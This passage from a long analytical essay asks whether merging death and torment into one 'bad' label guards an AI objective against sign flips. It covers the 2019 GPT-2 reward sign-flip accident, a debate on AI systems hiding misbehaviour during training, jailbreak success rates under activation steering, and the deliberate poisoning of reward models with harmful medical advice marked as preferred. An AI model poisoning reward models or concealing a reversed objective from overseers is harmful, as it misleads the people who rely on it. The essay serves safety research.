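The result also requires that nothing except V affects the labels. If a confusing description leads 10% of labellers to call torment good while 5% say the same of death, the log-odds put the two in the wrong order. The classifier also has to learn the probabilities accurately enough to rank even rare outcomes. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* shows that a model that predicts people's choices well enough is also likely to order items as their true rewards do, even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated. But this guarantee covers typical pairs, and a model could get a rare pair such as death and torment wrong with little effect on its overall accuracy.

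### Recovering a hidden scale from yes-or-no answers

Statisticians studied this problem long before anyone trained reward models. A latent-index model assumes that each yes-or-no answer depends on whether a hidden number exceeds a threshold. Like f above, the hidden number is often a weighted sum of things the researcher can observe.

The answers usually determine these weights only up to scale, as *Nonparametric maximum likelihood methods for binary response models with random coefficients* (2018) notes. Doubling f to -4 + 8a - 2s moves torment from -8 to -16, but it doesn't change any of the classes or the order of the outcomes, and a maximiser needs only the order.

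*Multivariate Ordered Discrete Response Models with Lattice Structures* (2025) proves a similar result for answers with several ordered levels, but needs further conditions to work out the distances between the thresholds. This is relevant to Yudkowsky's own version of the rule, which has a separate category for bad fates that are better than death. If a learner treats his categories as levels on one scale, the extra category gives it a second boundary to learn from about how people weigh suffering against death.

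One-bit compressed sensing, a signal-processing method, starts from the same kind of data. The learner gets only one bit, often the sign, from each of many measurements of an unknown signal. *The Mismatch Principle* (2018) describes this as a special case of a single-index model, in which each observation depends on one weighted sum. In value learning, the signal corresponds to the weights people put on different features, each measurement to the features of one outcome, and each sign to a label.

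Plan and Vershynin (2012), in *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression*, prove that a simple method can recover the direction of the signal. Each outcome has a label y, which is +1 or -1, and a list of numerical features a. From a set of allowed weights, the method chooses the weights x that maximize the sum of y(a·x) over the outcomes, where a·x is the weighted sum of an outcome's features. The allowed set can encode a belief that most features don't matter.

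If only k of n features matter, the number of labels the method needs grows roughly in proportion to k log(n/k). With 10 important features out of 1,000, that expression is about 46, before multiplying by a constant that depends on the accuracy required. The method works even if random errors flip each label with a probability just below one half, and it can be used without knowing how the weighted sum of the features affects the probability of a label.

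The theorem also covers perfectly consistent labels. If V were a weighted sum of features that met the theorem's conditions, the learner could work out the weights from all the labels together and use them to tell whether death or torment was worse, even if labellers called both bad every time.

Those conditions are hard to meet. Plan and Vershynin assume Gaussian measurements, so features vary smoothly and in every direction. They note that recovery without noise is impossible for some discrete measurements, including certain yes-or-no ones.

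The same problem appears if labellers see only whether everyone is alive (a = 1 or 0) and whether there is torment (t = 1 or 0). The scores -1 + 2a - 2t and -1 + 2a - 10t give the same label in all four cases. Both score quick death at -1, but the first scores torment with everyone alive at -1 too, while the second scores it at -9. Without examples of intermediate suffering, no set of consistent labels can distinguish the two scores.

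Human values probably aren't a weighted sum of a few simple features, but a neural network can build complicated features in its earlier layers and then take a weighted sum of those. The reward model in Ziegler and colleagues' work, for example, calculates its score as a linear function of a language model's final internal representation. The theory is therefore relevant to this last step, although the features generally won't satisfy the Gaussian assumption.

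Moving the threshold makes recovery easier. In signal processing, engineers do this by dithering, which adds a random shift to the threshold for each measurement. *A Unified Approach to Uniform Signal Recovery From Non-Linear Observations* (2020) shows that dithering can recover the signal to any desired precision, including its size, which a fixed threshold loses. Dithering also extends the theory beyond Gaussian measurements, according to *High Dimensional Statistical Estimation under Uniformly Dithered One-bit Quantization* (2022).

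Labellers with different standards produce something similar by accident. Suppose each labeller calls an outcome good if f is above a personal threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly between -3 and 3. One labeller in six then calls death good and none calls torment good, so the labels rank death above torment. If the thresholds run only from -1 to 1, everyone calls both outcomes bad. In these terms, Yudkowsky's rule forbids labellers from setting a threshold low enough to separate death from something worse.

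*1-Bit Matrix Completion* (2012) estimates the missing values in a mostly empty table, such as one of many users' ratings of many films. The paper reduces each film rating from a 1-to-5 scale to a single bit, then applies a method designed for binary data. This method performed significantly better than a standard one that had the full ratings. People's tastes overlap, so each binary rating carries some information about other users and films. The comparison shows that coarse data can still support finer predictions, although it doesn't directly test whether the method can order films inside the lower category.

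### Training a language model on log-odds

In an experiment on sentiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier on Amazon reviews, half positive and half negative. They used the classifier's log-odds that a piece of text was a positive review as the reward for a language model. They gave the model 32 to 64 tokens (words or parts of words) from a book, had it generate 24 more, and trained it to produce continuations with a higher reward.

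The experiment also tested how well a reward model could learn this score from choices. A simulated rater always picked the highest-scoring of several continuations, without revealing the scores. After 20,000 to 60,000 choices, training the language model with the learned reward worked nearly as well as training it with the log-odds directly. Although the classifier had learned from only two labels, its score provided a graded training signal.

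This supports the claim that log-odds work as a continuous objective. It doesn't show that they recover the levels missing from the labels, because the experiment didn't check whether the classifier scored terrible reviews below mildly disappointing ones. The score also seems to have become less reliable on text other than reviews. In 77% of cases, human evaluators preferred a model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to the one trained on the classifier's log-odds. Ziegler and colleagues had to penalise the language model for moving too far from ordinary text, because it would otherwise have produced incoherent continuations with high scores.

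### The lowest scores in real reward models

A reversed system would seek whatever its reward model scores lowest. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, examined what ten open reward models score lowest. They used the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

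Two models from the same developer gave their lowest scores to very different text. In the one based on Gemma 2, the lowest-scoring text was mostly words connected with violence and suffering, along with slurs and swear words. In the one based on Llama 3.2, it was mostly fragments of computer code, along with a few words for groups of people. Reversing the scores would therefore favour words about harm in the first model and mostly broken code in the second.

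Even where harmful words came last, their order didn't closely match how bad the things they name are. The Gemma-based model scored "massacres" at -9.31, slightly above "ransomware" at -9.38 and "murderers" at -9.50. Its average score across the tokens shared by all ten models was about -5.3, and "love" scored above 4. The model clearly separated very bad answers from ordinary ones, but the small differences among the very bad ones don't look like a meaningful ranking.

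In eight of the ten models, scores rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones, so these models distinguished good things more finely than bad things. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the models on average distinguished negative words more finely, though only five of the ten did so individually. The models therefore had some information about degrees of badness, but it had little effect on their scores under the first question. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking raters which answer is better, and never which is worse, may contribute to the weaker distinctions among bad things.

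They also found that common words tended to score higher, and that the underlying language model influenced the ranking. Such influences are to be expected when a network has to extrapolate. The reward models learned from comparisons of full answers, few of which would have been a single word or a fragment of code. The study doesn't show how any of these models would score detailed descriptions of death and torment, but it gives reason to doubt that the lowest score always belongs to the worst outcome.

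### Choices between goals that never appeared together

Reinforcement learning can also produce a ranking when the reward has only one positive level. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. An agent earned +1 for reaching its goal and lost 0.1 for every other step. Some agents had one goal throughout, such as a red cross. Others trained on one goal and then on a different one. Some mazes also contained a distractor that had no effect on the reward.

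Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 attempts per pair. They gave each object a single score, fitted to some of the pairs, and these scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' choices were this consistent even though training had not taught them how to choose between two goals.

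This result is better as evidence that agents extend what they have learned to new cases in a consistent way than as a test of objects with equal rewards. The two goals in a two-stage run each earned +1, but most of the test objects had earned that agent nothing, and some had a colour or shape that hadn't appeared in any agent's training.

The agents' rankings depended on features that the designers hadn't chosen to reward. An agent trained to reach a red cross could have learned to value redness, crosses or both, and agents generally relied more on shape than on colour. Agents also still valued goals from the first training stage somewhat after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could significantly change which one the agent preferred, even though each goal still earned the same reward.

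Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences with a weighted sum of colours and shapes, much like the index f. Their model used 57 shared settings to describe 298 agents, each with a network of 4.8 million parameters. The experiment covered only simple mazes and one kind of network, with one training run for each sequence of goals. The results suggest that a system trained on a merged category may well rank the outcomes inside it consistently, but that this ranking could come from the network's biases or training history instead of from V.

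## Does a network keep distinctions that its labels leave out?

Suppose labellers follow Yudkowsky's rule perfectly and the fitted score gives death and torment the same value. The network may still represent the two outcomes very differently. Its representation of an outcome is the list of numbers that its inner layers compute from a description. The system may also have learned facts about the world, such as how hard people will fight to avoid torture, and it can use them to answer questions or predict events even if they don't affect the score.

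The safety argument only needs the score to be coarse, but a fine-grained representation makes that coarseness easier to lose. Suppose the network's last layer receives two numbers for each outcome: h₁, which is 1 for anything at least as bad as death, and h₂, which is 1 only for torment. The layer computes

score = -2h₁ + w·h₂

If w is 0, death and torment both score -2, and after a sign flip both score 2. If a fault or later training moves w to -6, torment scores -8, and a sign flip then makes it the highest-scoring outcome. A system that starts with w at 0 therefore needs two errors before it seeks torment, while a system that maximises V needs only one. A network without h₂ would also first have to develop a way of recognising torment.

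### Ten classes recovered from five labels

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the classes into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They trained ResNet-18, an image network, on only the five merged labels until it classified every training picture correctly.

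Yang and colleagues found that the difference survived, although earlier work on neural collapse gave good reason to expect it to disappear. In neural collapse, the last-layer representations of all training examples with the same label shrink towards a single point. The representations in Yang and colleagues' experiment gathered into five tight clusters, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes. The grouping into ten appeared early in training, before training on the shared labels drew the pairs together, and was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

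The researchers measured how much information survived by running a clustering algorithm on the network's representations to find two groups within each merged label. They then trained a simple linear classifier using these groups as labels. It identified the original ten classes in new pictures with more than 93% accuracy, about as well as the same network does when it trains on all ten labels. The researchers had to tell the algorithm how many groups to look for and work out which group matched which class.

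The result depends on which classes the label merges. CIFAR-100, a similar collection, comes with 20 natural groups of five classes each. A network trained on those groups separated only some of the classes inside them. Crabs and lobsters overlapped, and so did bicycles and motorcycles, although both kinds of bike stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When the researchers instead put the classes into 20 groups at random, the network separated them much better.

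Death and torment can be as different as dogs and airplanes or as similar as crabs and lobsters, depending on how they are described. An empty planet and a crowded torture chamber have little in common. A slow, painful death and a long illness that someone barely survives are much more alike, and labellers may see more cases like the second pair.

Yang and colleagues found the hidden structure in ResNet and DenseNet networks, but not in VGG, an older design. Its strength also varied with the training settings. A developer therefore can't assume that merging labels will either remove a distinction from the representation or preserve it.

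### Why coarse labels can weaken finer features

In *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical reason to expect a network to lose distinctions that its labels leave out. They analyse a two-layer network trained to distinguish two broad categories, such as cats and dogs. In their idealised pictures, some patches show a feature common to the whole category, such as the shape of a cat's ears. Others show a feature specific to one subclass, such as the coat of one breed.

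At the start of training, the network responds about equally to features shared by a whole category and features specific to one subclass. If a category has k equally common subclasses, each subclass feature appears about k times less often than the shared one, so the neurons that detect it strengthen about k times more slowly. Once the shared feature is enough to classify the training pictures, there is little error left to learn from, and the subclass detectors end up about k times weaker. If people label each subclass separately, both kinds of detector strengthen at similar speeds.

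Suppose "bad" covered 50 equally common kinds of outcome, including torment. By this analysis, the network's response to the features specific to torment would be about one-fiftieth as strong as its response to the features that all bad outcomes share. In the earlier example, h₂ would be about 0.02 instead of 1, so w would have to be 50 times larger to have the same effect on the score.

The two results are compatible. Yang and colleagues tested whether any usable difference remained, while Hong and colleagues calculated how strongly the network responded to it. A clustering algorithm can pick up a faint difference. The mathematical result also applies only when many subclasses share a feature. Dogs and airplanes share very little, so a network probably has to learn separate features for each, even to give them the same label. Crabs and lobsters have much more in common, which may be why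 their representations overlapped.

Hong and colleagues also assume that common and subclass features are equally strong and completely uncorrelated, that every label is correct, and that every training picture contains the common feature. Real data won't meet these assumptions exactly. If a few pictures lacked the common feature, the network would have some reason to learn the rarer ones, though the researchers expect that it might overfit first. Yang and colleagues prove a result in the other direction, also for a simplified network. If the data form four well-separated clusters that share two labels, the network's hidden layer keeps all four apart.

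More recent work shows that networks can learn rich representations even from very coarse labels. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained hundreds of image networks on between 2 and 64 broad classes. Networks trained on eight classes, where each label carries at most three bits of information about a picture, matched human judgements of object similarity more closely than networks trained on 1,000 classes or any other model in the comparison. The human data came from about 4.7 million trials in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures.

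The choice of boundaries mattered. When the researchers based the classes on simple pixel statistics, the networks' representations matched brain activity less well than those of an untrained network. The better labels mostly came from the representations of other trained networks and may have passed on some of what those networks had learned, although labels from a hand-built hierarchy of categories produced similar trends. The study measured similarity across many kinds of object and didn't test whether a clustering algorithm could recover merged classes. Still, it is evidence that a network trained on three-bit labels can learn more than three bits' worth of distinctions.

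### What a language model has learned before the first label

The image networks in these experiments learned only from their labels. A language model learns from a vast amount of text before it receives any value labels, so it probably already represents the difference between death and torment.

The relevant text includes medical studies as well as horror stories. *Tisagenlecleucel yields superior patient-reported health-related quality of life*, a study of lymphoma patients, converts answers to a standard health questionnaire into a number. On the German version of the scale, which reflects the general population's preferences, 1 is perfect health, 0 is death, and the worst state scores -0.661. Anyone who reads such studies can learn that people rank some states below death, and roughly which ones.

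Models can also use what they have read to predict ordinary preferences. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues showed pairs of life stories to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The stories varied in features like income, length of life and working conditions, so the result is evidence of detailed knowledge about everyday values, but not about torment.

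Language models tend to represent broad distinctions more clearly than fine ones. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) examined how seven models represent text that people had sorted into 28 emotions. The representations formed the most clearly separated clusters when the researchers divided them into two groups. Dividing them further brought the groups closer to the 28 human labels, so the finer distinctions were present but less prominent.

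The models' answers were a less accurate guide to what they represented. Even when given the full list of 28 emotions, the six larger models chose the right one only 21% to 27% of the time, partly because they had trouble producing the exact label. A developer checking whether a system distinguishes death from torment would therefore need to examine its internal representations as well as ask it.

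In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) looked at 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, weapons and employment scams. For each kind, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones. The 55 probes relied on nearly the same direction in the activations. In all but one layer, that direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the probes.

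The experiment can't show that the model treats all harms alike, because every probe compared one kind of harm with safe text and could succeed by detecting harm in general, without telling a scam from a weapon. Each probe also used only ten harmful prompts and ten safe ones. When the researchers removed a probe's direction from the activations, a new probe trained on what remained still did well, so the model held more information about harm than the shared direction captured.

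### From representations to reward scores

A reward model starts as a language model, so it inherits these representations. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features that people can often interpret. From 16,384 features, they picked 32 that were related to safety and differed clearly between chosen and rejected answers.

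The top-ranked feature responded to text that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. That category is broad, which fits the idea that what rejected answers have in common is the easiest thing to learn. But the researchers didn't separate the effects of training the reward model on the pairs from the effects of pretraining.

A representation of torment would be dangerous mainly if it affected the score. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds an autoencoder into the reward model so that people can trace each score to a few features. A developer with such a tool could look for a feature specific to torment and check its weight, which corresponds to w in the earlier example. A weight of zero would be reassuring, but the developer would still have to rule out other features that track torment less obviously.

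Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that pretraining influences the scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, they compared ten reward models built on two families of language model, Llama and Gemma. They used 54 variations of prompts asking for the greatest thing ever, the worst thing ever and so on. When a prompt asked for something good, the Llama-based models ranked words about achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower.

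The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original language models assigned to these words before any preference training. It also appeared when Christian and colleagues trained reward models from both families on identical preference data. They varied the source and amount of data and describe the effect as surprisingly durable.

If the labels leave the order of death and torment open, pretraining may therefore decide which of them scores lower.

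### Knowledge that can steer choice

Yudkowsky warns that unlikely errors could still identify V, and that they might do so "in a goal-valent way". He doesn't define the term, but a natural reading is that information is goal-valent if it affects which final outcomes a system tries to bring about.

By this definition, knowledge can influence a system's actions without being goal-valent. A system whose goal is to build a bridge might predict that threatening workers with torture would make them flee, and so avoid making the threat. Its knowledge of what people dread changes its plan but not its goal. If the goal were reversed, the system would try to prevent bridges. The knowledge becomes goal-valent only if torment itself raises or lowers the system's score.

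The distinction between understanding a goal and wanting it also matters in an older debate. *varieties of doom*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that AIs will probably understand what people mean by their goals before becoming superintelligent. A commenter compares this with a passage by Bostrom, in which an AI may understand that its programmers meant something else and still pursue the goal they wrote. Both claims can be true, and when a label is coarse, it is an advantage that understanding and wanting can differ.

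Experiments on current models show how wide the gap can be. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four models the records of 768 patients and asked whether each patient had a high or low risk of diabetes. They also told the models which mistake was worse and by how much, for example that missing a case was 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A sensible decision-maker should answer "high" more often as missed cases become worse, and less often as false alarms become worse.

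The models' activations contained the information they needed. Given one patient who developed diabetes and one who didn't, a probe on those activations could tell which was which about 83% of the time. In every model, another probe could detect which kind of mistake the prompt called worse. Yet the models' answers often moved in the same direction whichever mistake the prompt called worse. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed both of the researchers' tests.

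Choices about pain can be just as erratic. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) tested several older models on a game in which the highest-scoring option came with a stated amount of pain. One model, Command R+, mostly gave up points once the pain passed a certain intensity, but went back to maximising points when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play 78% of the time when the pain was "extremely intense" and only 8% of the time when it was "excruciating". Both models presumably knew English well enough to rank "excruciating" pain as worse than "extremely intense" pain.

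Models with similar knowledge can also put very different prices on pain. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six models money in return for accepting a painful stimulus at half the tolerance threshold. Four started to accept at €1 to €5, GPT-4o started at almost €150, and Mixtral refused altogether.

These studies weaken the argument that a system will inevitably act on whatever it knows about human dread, but they don't show that this knowledge won't affect its goals. The tested models were answering questions, not searching for the plan with the highest score, and more capable models may apply what they know to their decisions more consistently. Developers also work hard to make models apply their knowledge, because a medical assistant that ignores the harm of a missed diagnosis is a bad product.

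Someone can use a concept inside a model to steer the model's behaviour. When Shah and colleagues pushed a model's activations away from the shared harm direction, the success rate of one automated attack on its safeguards fell from 94% to 50%. An accidental push the other way would presumably make harmful answers more common. The direction they used was broad, so this is closer to steering with a coarse "bad" label than with a concept of torment, but the same technique works on any concept that someone can find a direction for.

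### Filtering the training text

The surest way to stop knowledge from becoming goal-valent is to keep it out of the system, which developers can try to do by removing documents from the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use the information when someone supplied it in a prompt.

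Torment would be much harder to filter out than a specialised branch of biology, because suffering comes up in medicine, history, law, religion and a large share of fiction. The filter would also have to remove the lymphoma study, because one sentence in it explains that negative values are worse than death. Even if a filter caught every explicit comparison, a model that understood pain and duration could combine the two. An assistant that knew nothing about severe suffering couldn't help a doctor or recognise an abusive request.

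Filtering therefore suits the narrow task AGI Yudkowsky has in mind better than it suits a general assistant. In a general language model, filtering could at best make the concept of torment weaker or less detailed, which would help a little if it also made the concept harder for a system with a faulty objective to find.

### Working out why the labellers chose a label

The learner described so far only fits the labels. A more capable one might model why people gave them. In *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, Charlie Steiner (2019) reviews his own failed attempts to get an AI to learn the concept people meant to teach it. He starts with a system much like Soares's, trained on labelled examples of good behaviour. The rule that best predicts which examples people provide is "whatever people would offer as an example", including their mistakes, rather than "good behaviour".

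A system that learned that rule perfectly would predict that labellers mark both death and torment "bad", and it would still treat the two alike. Steiner considers this the wrong rule to learn, because the system would also copy human errors. If a realistic plastic strawberry fooled people into calling it a strawberry, the system would call it one too.

He therefore looked for something like cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system assumes that its data come from someone who knows the true goal and tries to infer that goal. If that person shows it only real strawberries, the goal is presumably real strawberries. This approach solves the plastic strawberry problem, but it undoes the merger of death and worse than death.

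Suppose the learner considers two explanations of the labels. Either the labellers think torment is far worse than death, at -1,000 against 0, and follow a rule that merges them, or they really see no difference and put both at 0. Both explanations predict the same labels, so more labels can't change their relative probability. If everything the learner has read makes the first explanation 99 times as likely as the second, it stays 99 times as likely. The learner's estimate for torment is then

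0.99 × (-1,000) + 0.01 × 0 = -990

Explaining the labelling rule to the learner makes it easier to infer that people see a difference between death and worse than death, since nobody needs a rule against distinguishing two things they consider equal. The instructions would be especially informative if they used a phrase like "dead or worse".

A good enough learner might also work out that its designers wanted it to ignore the difference, and do so. But a model of the labellers that can predict which label they would give can probably also predict which outcome they would dread more. Only a small change separates an objective that depends on the first prediction from one that depends on the second. That change is much smaller than the label rule alone would suggest, and it is smallest for the systems that model people most accurately.

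Steiner gives one reason to doubt that such a model would contain V in a form that is easy to extract. What people judge to be good depends on context, and he found that detailed models of humans have no single component that is "the values". This doubt is weaker for death versus torment than for most comparisons, because people's judgements about extreme torture are fairly stable. To do great harm, a faulty objective would need only the part of V that ranks the worst outcomes.

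### Students that outperform their teachers

Experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation test whether a capable model can learn what flawed labels were meant to teach it. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The larger model consistently did better than the smaller one. GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks when it was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model with a method that reinforced its own confident answers.

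The student could do this because pretraining had already given it a good idea of the task, so the labels mainly had to indicate which task it was. This supports the worry that a system given crude value labels might learn human values more accurately than the labels express them.

Merged labels are imperfect in a different way. A weak teacher's errors conflict with its correct labels, so a student that finds the underlying pattern can recognise some of them as errors. If labellers always mark both death and torment "bad", nothing in the labels looks like a mistake, and a student that treats the two as equal fits them perfectly. Burns and colleagues also found much weaker generalisation when they trained reward models, where the student usually made up only about a tenth of the gap between its teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels. However, they used 2023 models and made no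 deliberate attempt to infer the labellers' reasons, which would be most likely to lead a student to distinguish death from torment.

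## What happens when a learned objective is reversed?

In 2019 a coding mistake at OpenAI reversed a language model's objective during training. The model kept functioning and learned to write the kind of text that its labellers had been told to reject most firmly. More recently, researchers have reversed reward models on purpose by training them on a small number of wrong labels. Both cases suggest that a small change to an ordinary design can reverse its objective.

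### The GPT-2 accident

Ziegler and colleagues were training a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue excerpts from books in a positive and happy way. In their main experiments, a reward model learned from labellers' choices of the happiest of four continuations, and training then adjusted GPT-2 to raise the following quantity:

R = r - βK, where K = log(π / ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives to a continuation, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it. K is positive when π is higher than ρ, so subtracting it discourages unnatural text. β sets the strength of this penalty. In a test without the penalty, the model wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

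A reorganisation of the code then introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. They don't give the arithmetic, but their explanation works if the first flip reversed all of R, including the penalty, and the second restored the penalty's original sign.

| Objective | What training favours |
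|---|---|
| r - βK (intended) | Happy text that reads naturally |
| -r + βK (everything reversed) | Low-scoring text that the original model would hardly ever write, which is mostly gibberish |
| -r - βK (only the score reversed) | Low-scoring text that reads naturally |

The run ended up with the objective in the last row. GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggest giving labellers something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, so that any of them could stop a run that was going wrong.

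The accident supports one premise of Yudkowsky's argument, that a sign flip can leave a system's competence intact. It also shows how much the number of errors needed to produce fluent explicit text depends on how the program is written. On the reading above, either flip alone would have rewarded gibberish. If the program had reversed r before subtracting the penalty, a single flip would have produced fluent explicit text.

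### How explicit text came to score lowest

The instructions required labellers to treat "sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content" as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if it expressed a positive attitude.

It is less clear how the reward model learned this rule. Picking the best of four continuations doesn't rank the other three. But in an earlier version of the project, labellers gave ratings from 1 to 10, and Ziegler and colleagues don't say which version the reversed run used. Their account of the bug mentions "very low ratings", which fits the earlier version better, though they may have used the phrase loosely. If the reversed run used ratings, the reward model scored explicit text lowest because labellers had rated it lowest.

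Even if labellers only picked the best continuation, the reward model could still learn from how often each kind of text lost. If a continuation competes with three neutral ones that each score 0, and labellers pick it 10% of the time, its best-fitting score is about -1.1. At 1% the score is about -3.5, and at 0.1% it is about -5.8. A sad but inoffensive continuation wins occasionally, because the other three may be sadder. Explicit text loses to anything inoffensive, so its score falls further, even though labellers never rank the losing continuations against each other. Death and torment got different scores in the same way when raters compared each of them with an injury.

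Some of the project's runs also collected new labels on the model's latest output during training. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a shorter account of the same work, puts the typical delay between generating a sample and receiving its label at about 30 minutes. If the reversed run worked this way, labellers would have seen the explicit text while training continued, but their answers wouldn't have corrected the model, because a reward model that recognises bad text more accurately only makes a reversed objective more effective.

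Labellers in such a run would also have faced questions in which all four continuations were explicit. Because they had to pick one, they would have ranked texts within the worst category. A developer who wants to merge death and torment would need either to let labellers declare a tie or to discard such questions.

### Marking a category as the worst

The rule about explicit text was a safeguard, but after the sign flip it determined what GPT-2 wrote. Without it, the reversed model would presumably have written gloomy stories. This is a small version of the danger Yudkowsky describes.

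The accident didn't test his remedy. The instructions already put explicit text and other offensive text under one rule, and the reversed model wrote only explicit text. Explicit text may have scored lower than, say, racist abuse. It may also have been easier for GPT-2 to generate, in which case the penalty for unnatural text would have favoured it.

The second explanation matters for merged labels. Ziegler and colleagues show that the best policy for an objective like R gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ × exp(r/β). Reversing the score changes this to ρ × exp(-r/β). If continuations describing death and torment have the same score, the reversal multiplies their original probabilities by the same factor, so the reversed model produces them in the same proportion as the original model did.

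For example, suppose the original model describes quick deaths nine times as often as torment, and β is 0.5.

| How far torment scores below death | Torment as a share of the two after the flip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 2.5 | 94% |

A tie therefore keeps torment at its original share relative to death and does not rule it out. In the last row, which uses the gap that indirect comparisons produced in the earlier example, torment accounts for almost all of the two outcomes' combined share. A system that maximised its score with no penalty for unnatural behaviour would choose torment after the flip in both of the last two rows.

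GPT-2's output was "maximally bad" only by the standard of its instructions. Explicit fiction is far from anyone's worst outcome, and the model was writing a couple of dozen words at a time, not acting in the world. Ziegler and colleagues also don't report whether the reversed model moved towards the worst explicit text or produced any explicit text regardless of how bad it was. That detail would matter most for a merged category.

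### The 2020 argument about powerful systems

People who had considered sign flips a remote possibility now had a real example. In 2020, a LessWrong user called Anirandis asked how likely a bug was to cause a hyperexistential catastrophe. Anirandis had previously thought the worst cases were extremely unlikely, and later recalled an initial estimate of about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten.

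One commenter thought the naive estimate was close to zero, because a flipped sign produces the worst outcome for people only if nearly everything else is right, including the system's description of what people value and its competence in pursuing its goal. If the description is wrong, the system just uses people for fuel and building material. The commenter also denied that GPT-2's output had been anywhere near maximally bad.

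Another commenter put the chance that a system trained from scratch on the opposite of the intended objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed at under one in a million. The commenter thought such a system would most likely fail to learn at all, as had happened the many times they had made the same mistake. They didn't give a lower number mainly because they distrusted tiny probabilities in general.

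A third participant replied that a one-in-a-million chance was probably still far too high for something so bad. This participant had a more concrete reason for not giving a lower estimate, which was that the error had already happened in an important system at a major AI company, and more care in future might reduce the probability by only a factor of ten or so. The same participant thought that people would probably catch the error in time, but that prevention took little enough effort to be worth promoting. The advocate of early detection expected such bugs to happen again without much effect on the world, and feared that warning machine-learning researchers about them would make concerns about AI risk look crazy.

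The estimate of one in a million applies only to a system that starts out knowing nothing, whereas GPT-2 had learned from a large body of text before preference training began. The commenter allowed that a sign flip might be possible in a system that already knew a great deal and then received a goal written as a program, but doubted that anyone would build AGI that way. In current training, the system also acquires knowledge before preferences, but a reward model isn't a goal that the system reads and takes literally.

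The same distinction affects whether a reversed system could hide the problem. Anirandis asked whether such a system might behave well during training and turn on people later. The answer was that deception takes time to learn, so a system trained from scratch would reveal the problem before it learned to hide it. That is less reassuring for a model that can write persuasively and reason about other people before preference training begins.

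The early-detection argument also relied on the claim that OpenAI had switched its system off, but the researchers said they noticed the error only after training had finished. The delay did no harm because GPT-2 could only write text, but the episode is weak evidence that people will be watching when such an error occurs. One participant in a related discussion pointed out that companies are unlikely to pause training overnight because computing time is expensive.

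That discussion also covered errors after deployment. A programmer might change what a database setting means without updating every program that reads it, and a system that was still learning would start to lower the number it was supposed to raise. Anirandis came to find this more worrying than a bug during training and hoped that automatic checks would catch it. The reply was that organisations with automatic checks and careful developers still have accidents, because every safeguard sometimes fails.

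Nearly everyone in these exchanges expected people to catch an obvious reversal. They disagreed mostly about how much weight to give the very small chance that people would miss it. The break-even point in Tomasik's rough calculation was one in a million, so calling the probability tiny doesn't settle the question.

### Reversing a reward model with wrong labels

Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in every training pair also reverses an objective, because the Bradley-Terry model then fits the same scores with the opposite sign. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) tests what happens when wrong labels cover only one subject.

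Puri and Prakash started with two open reward models from the same developer, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. Both had been trained on 26 million preference pairs. Puri and Prakash trained each model further on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions or, in a separate run, to financial ones. Each pair contained sound advice and plausible but harmful advice, with the harmful answer marked as better. In one example, a two-year-old has just had her first seizure during a fever. The sound answer recommends that a doctor see her that day, while the harmful answer advises that there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department.

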